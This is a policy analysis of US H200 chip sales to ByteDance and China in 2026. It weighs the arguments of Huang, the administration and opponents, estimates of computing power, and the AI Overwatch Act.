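Selling ByteDance these chips in large numbers is probably not in the United States' interest, on the evidence so far, though the 10,000 or so H200s that reached the company were too few to matter much either way. Supporters expect such sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Opponents expect them to ease China's shortage of computing power and help its military. Neither prediction had a fair test in 2026, because the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. But Huawei seems to have been selling all the AI chips it could make. While that lasts, each H200 sold to a Chinese company adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei.

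### The case for selling

Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, 11 days after the company announced his resignation, and continued to defend sales to China. In remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December, he argued that restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). In written testimony to the Senate two days later, he made the broader argument that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

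The argument depends largely on software, because ByteDance would find it harder to switch to Huawei the more code its engineers wrote for CUDA.

Huang also cites the potential revenue. In May 2025 he valued China's AI market at $50 billion, and revenue on that scale could pay for a lot of American research. Actual sales have been far smaller. EconoTimes reported that H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year. The revenue argument therefore depends on the Chinese government allowing sales on the scale Huang described.

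The White House has put more emphasis on the limits of the chip sales it allowed. Michael Kratsios, its chief technology adviser, told a House committee in January that the H200 was a "suboptimal chip" and that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips would stay off limits, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. He added that Chinese companies could not use H200s to build data centres abroad and compete with American cloud companies. When a Democrat asked about uses such as nuclear weapon design, he replied that China already had chips that could do that work.

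Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was similarly cautious in July when he told Congress that BIS had screened the buyers, refused some orders and made buyers accept inspections. He did not say whether any inspections had taken place, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

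Huang's argument and the administration's don't fit together well. Selling a small number of older chips is less risky, but it also does little to keep ByteDance on Nvidia's software or to take customers from Huawei. To get the benefits Huang describes, the US would have to sell far more chips than Kratsios and Kessler were defending.

### The case against

Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation and hurt America's chances of winning the AI competition. Much of his argument depends on the claim that computing power is what China lacks most. Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as their main bottleneck, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security.

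A shortage of chips slows research as well as training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research, such as trying out new training methods. More chips also help a company improve its products, which bring in revenue it can spend on further research. ByteDance would benefit in all these ways, since it trains models, employs a large research team and runs a very popular chatbot.

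Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has also said that the US should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in restricting these sales, as Nvidia does in making them.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants Congress to treat AI chips like weapons. He said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could sell as many as he liked if they were only for video games, but that they concern "the future of military warfare", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

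Opponents also doubt that selling chips creates lasting dependence. FDD argued that Chinese officials were letting in H200s to give companies relief while they prepared to switch to Chinese chips, and that officials could reverse the decision later. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found similar reasoning among participants in the Chinese debate, many of whom considered imported chips useful but too easy for Washington to cut off. This worry was reasonable, because the US had reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025. Even generous sales might therefore not have persuaded ByteDance to put off learning to use Huawei's chips.

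### ByteDance and the Chinese military

ByteDance does not seem to be on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were on the list, but did not include ByteDance. In July FDD wrote that the Pentagon had identified Alibaba as a military company in June, but said only that ByteDance had "extensive ties to Beijing", without describing them.

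The list made little practical difference to H200 licences anyway. BIS approved as many chips for Tencent as for ByteDance.

FDD and CNAS are concerned about what ByteDance could do for the Chinese military, or be made to do, but they cite no case of it doing such work. CNAS notes that Chinese law requires companies to assist military and security organisations. It also cites Georgetown University research on organisations that had won several AI-related contracts from the Chinese military, which found that nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Private ownership is therefore weak evidence that a company has no military customers, but the finding does not show that ByteDance has any.

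The best-documented military use involves DeepSeek rather than ByteDance. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, refers to dozens of Chinese military tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military contractor can use its models without DeepSeek's help. ByteDance has published some of its models too, so contractors could use those in a similar way even if military users were banned from renting ByteDance's chips.

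Enforcement would be difficult in any case. IAPS argues that an American exporter can't confirm where chips are once they are in China, or what users do with them. CNAS says Huawei probably obtained nearly three million chip dies from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, before researchers discovered the arrangement in late 2024. Tracking the chips' location would help detect physical diversion, but would not reveal who was using them over a network.

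Kratsios's reply about existing chips is somewhat persuasive here. Many military tasks need far fewer chips than a chatbot with 200 million daily users, and China can make enough chips for them itself. The H200s would matter more if the military needed a very capable general model, since training one takes many thousands of chips.

### How much computing power the sales could add

CNAS published the most detailed public estimate in January 2026. Using Epoch AI's sales data, it assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and put the American share at 85%, or 1.7 million. The January rule allowed exports of up to half that number, or 850,000 chips. Adding AMD's MI325X brought the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 in 2026, based on an average of forecasts by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg. American exports at the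 cap would have been 2.3 times China's production.

Other groups expected an even larger effect. IAPS also used the figure of 890,000 chips, but calculated that they would increase China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. In March, the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, about four times China's own production, which implies Chinese output of only about 250,000 H200 equivalents.

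These estimates of Chinese production now look low. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei alone will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H200s. If that is right, exports at the cap would roughly double China's new supply rather than at least triple it. The table compares various numbers of H200s with both estimates.

| | H200s | Compared with 390,000 (CNAS) | Compared with 880,000 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
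| Delivered to ByteDance by August | about 10,000 | 3% | 1% |
| Licensed by the US for ByteDance | 75,000 | 19% | 9% |
| Nvidia's sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, estimated from revenue | 89,000 to 120,000 | 23% to 31% | 10% to 14% |
| ByteDance's full Nvidia plan, if spent only on H200s | 529,000 to 715,000 | 136% to 183% | 60% to 81% |
| The cap for all Chinese buyers, including AMD chips | 890,000 | 228% | 101% |

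Even if the higher estimate of Chinese production is right, the full Nvidia plan would have been a major addition to China's computing power. The licence for 75,000 chips was much less significant.

The cap may not have been a firm limit. CNAS warned that officials could approve exports above it, and they may have done so for AMD. Based on CNAS's sales figures, the cap for AMD's MI325X would be about 41,000 H200 equivalents, but by May BIS had licensed 300,000 MI325X chips, each more powerful than an H200. It is also possible that AMD sold more chips in the United States than CNAS assumed, in which case the actual cap would be higher.

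The effect on the American lead depends on total sales. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated how much AI computing power the US and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports or smuggling, the US would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because the results depend on how many chips China would buy and whether developers use Blackwell's fast 4-bit arithmetic. The US never allowed unrestricted sales, so these figures are more useful as a warning about a looser policy than as a forecast of the January rule's effects.

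### What American customers might lose

Selling ByteDance H200s from stock need not deprive American customers of chips they want. In its March report, the Institute for Progress found only weak evidence that American customers wanted Nvidia's leftover H200s at current prices. By then Nvidia had up to 950,000 of these chips, including about 250,000 new ones it had made for China.

Making more H200s uses memory that is also needed for the newer B200, and manufacturers were short of that memory. The Institute for Progress estimated that 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is more than twice as fast, the United States would lose 1.7 units of computing power for every unit China gained. At that rate, making the 75,000 H200s licensed for ByteDance would delay about 56,000 B200s. The estimate assumes that memory makers could not increase their output at all, so it is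 probably near the upper end. Selling existing chips would not cause this delay, so the case for selling was strongest while Nvidia still had old stock.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump said he would allow H200 sales. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared the bill to the way Congress oversees arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill because he thought it would weaken the president's position against China. Darrell Issa, a Republican and the only member to vote present, said Congress was "not a good regulator".

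The vote did not clearly show whether the committee opposed H200 sales to China. The committee rejected, along party lines, an amendment declaring that these sales endangered national security. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, said he would have preferred a ban on the H200.

The bill sorts chips into two groups. The June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), would ban sales to Chinese companies of data-centre chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which includes Blackwell. It would also ban sales of any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of at least 4,800, so Nvidia could not sell them a new chip designed to fall just below the upper limit. The H200 is below the upper limit and was already on sale before that date, so it falls into the less restricted group.

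For an H200 sale to ByteDance, the June version would have worked as follows:

1. All existing licences for Chinese companies would end, including the one for ByteDance's 75,000 chips.
2. BIS would refuse new applications until 14 days after the government had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.
3. BIS could then approve a sale only after giving two congressional committees at least 30 days' notice, with the buyer, the quantity and the conditions.
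4. BIS would have to certify that it could verify and enforce a ban on ByteDance supporting China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, even indirectly.
5. Congress could block the sale by passing a joint resolution, though the president could veto it.

The certification might have been a bigger obstacle than the vote in Congress. Officials would have had to explain how the licence dealt with Chinese laws that require companies to help the security services, and it is hard to see what licence condition could do that. But the bill exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so ByteDance could probably still have bought Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards.

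Supporters then attached the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee.

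The remaining obstacle was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He opened a hearing with Huang the same day by saying of advanced chips going to China that "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

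According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the compromise would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access to chips abroad. Two related bills would require companies to track exported chips and would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. It is unclear whether the compromise still cancels existing H200 licences. In early December, Congress had not published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

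### What ByteDance's year shows

ByteDance raised its spending during the year and gave a larger share to Chinese chips, even though the US had licensed H200s for it. This is weak evidence against Huang's view, because ByteDance could import hardly any H200s, and its purchases therefore show little about what it would have chosen if it could.

Events in 2025 give Huang's side some support. ByteDance planned its large purchase from Huawei after the US halted H20 sales and left it short of chips. Its orders for the RTX Pro 5500 in 2026 suggest that the restrictions did not end its demand for Nvidia's products.

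However, ByteDance planned the Huawei purchase alongside a much larger one from Nvidia, which suggests that it is short of computing power rather than choosing between suppliers.

The weakest part of the case for selling is the assumption that ByteDance is free to choose which chips it buys. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, said the Chinese government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Chinese officials could tighten import limits once Huawei caught up, so American approval of the sales wouldn't guarantee Nvidia a place in the Chinese market.

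The opponents' prediction is just as untested, because ten thousand H200s were too few to transform Chinese AI and ByteDance also had access to better Nvidia chips abroad. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If so, the H200s that China imported probably made little difference to its best models in 2026. H200s would be worth more to ByteDance now that the US has restricted renting chips abroad.

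### What evidence would settle the question

The best test would be a year in which ByteDance could import as many H200s as it wanted. If Huang is right, ByteDance would buy fewer Huawei chips than it had planned, and its engineers would spend less time adapting models to them. If his opponents are right, it would buy every chip it could get from both Nvidia and Huawei and train larger models.

Such a year is unlikely, but Huawei's prices could provide some of the same evidence. They rose by about 20% in 2026, which suggests that customers wanted more chips than Huawei could make. If H200 imports increased and Huawei then had to cut prices or was left with unsold chips, that would be good evidence that Nvidia was taking business from it. Comparing companies that received about 10,000 H200s with similar companies that received none would provide weaker evidence, because Chinese officials chose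 who got the chips.

To check for military use, researchers could search Chinese procurement records for Doubao and Volcano Engine, as others have done for DeepSeek. BIS could publish the results of any inspections it has carried out. Senators may soon ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about them. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), the Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for him if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

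The June version of the AI Overwatch Act would also have required the government to address the dispute in a strategy. The government would have had to determine whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if its companies could buy American ones, and to estimate what China could achieve with Chinese chips alone.
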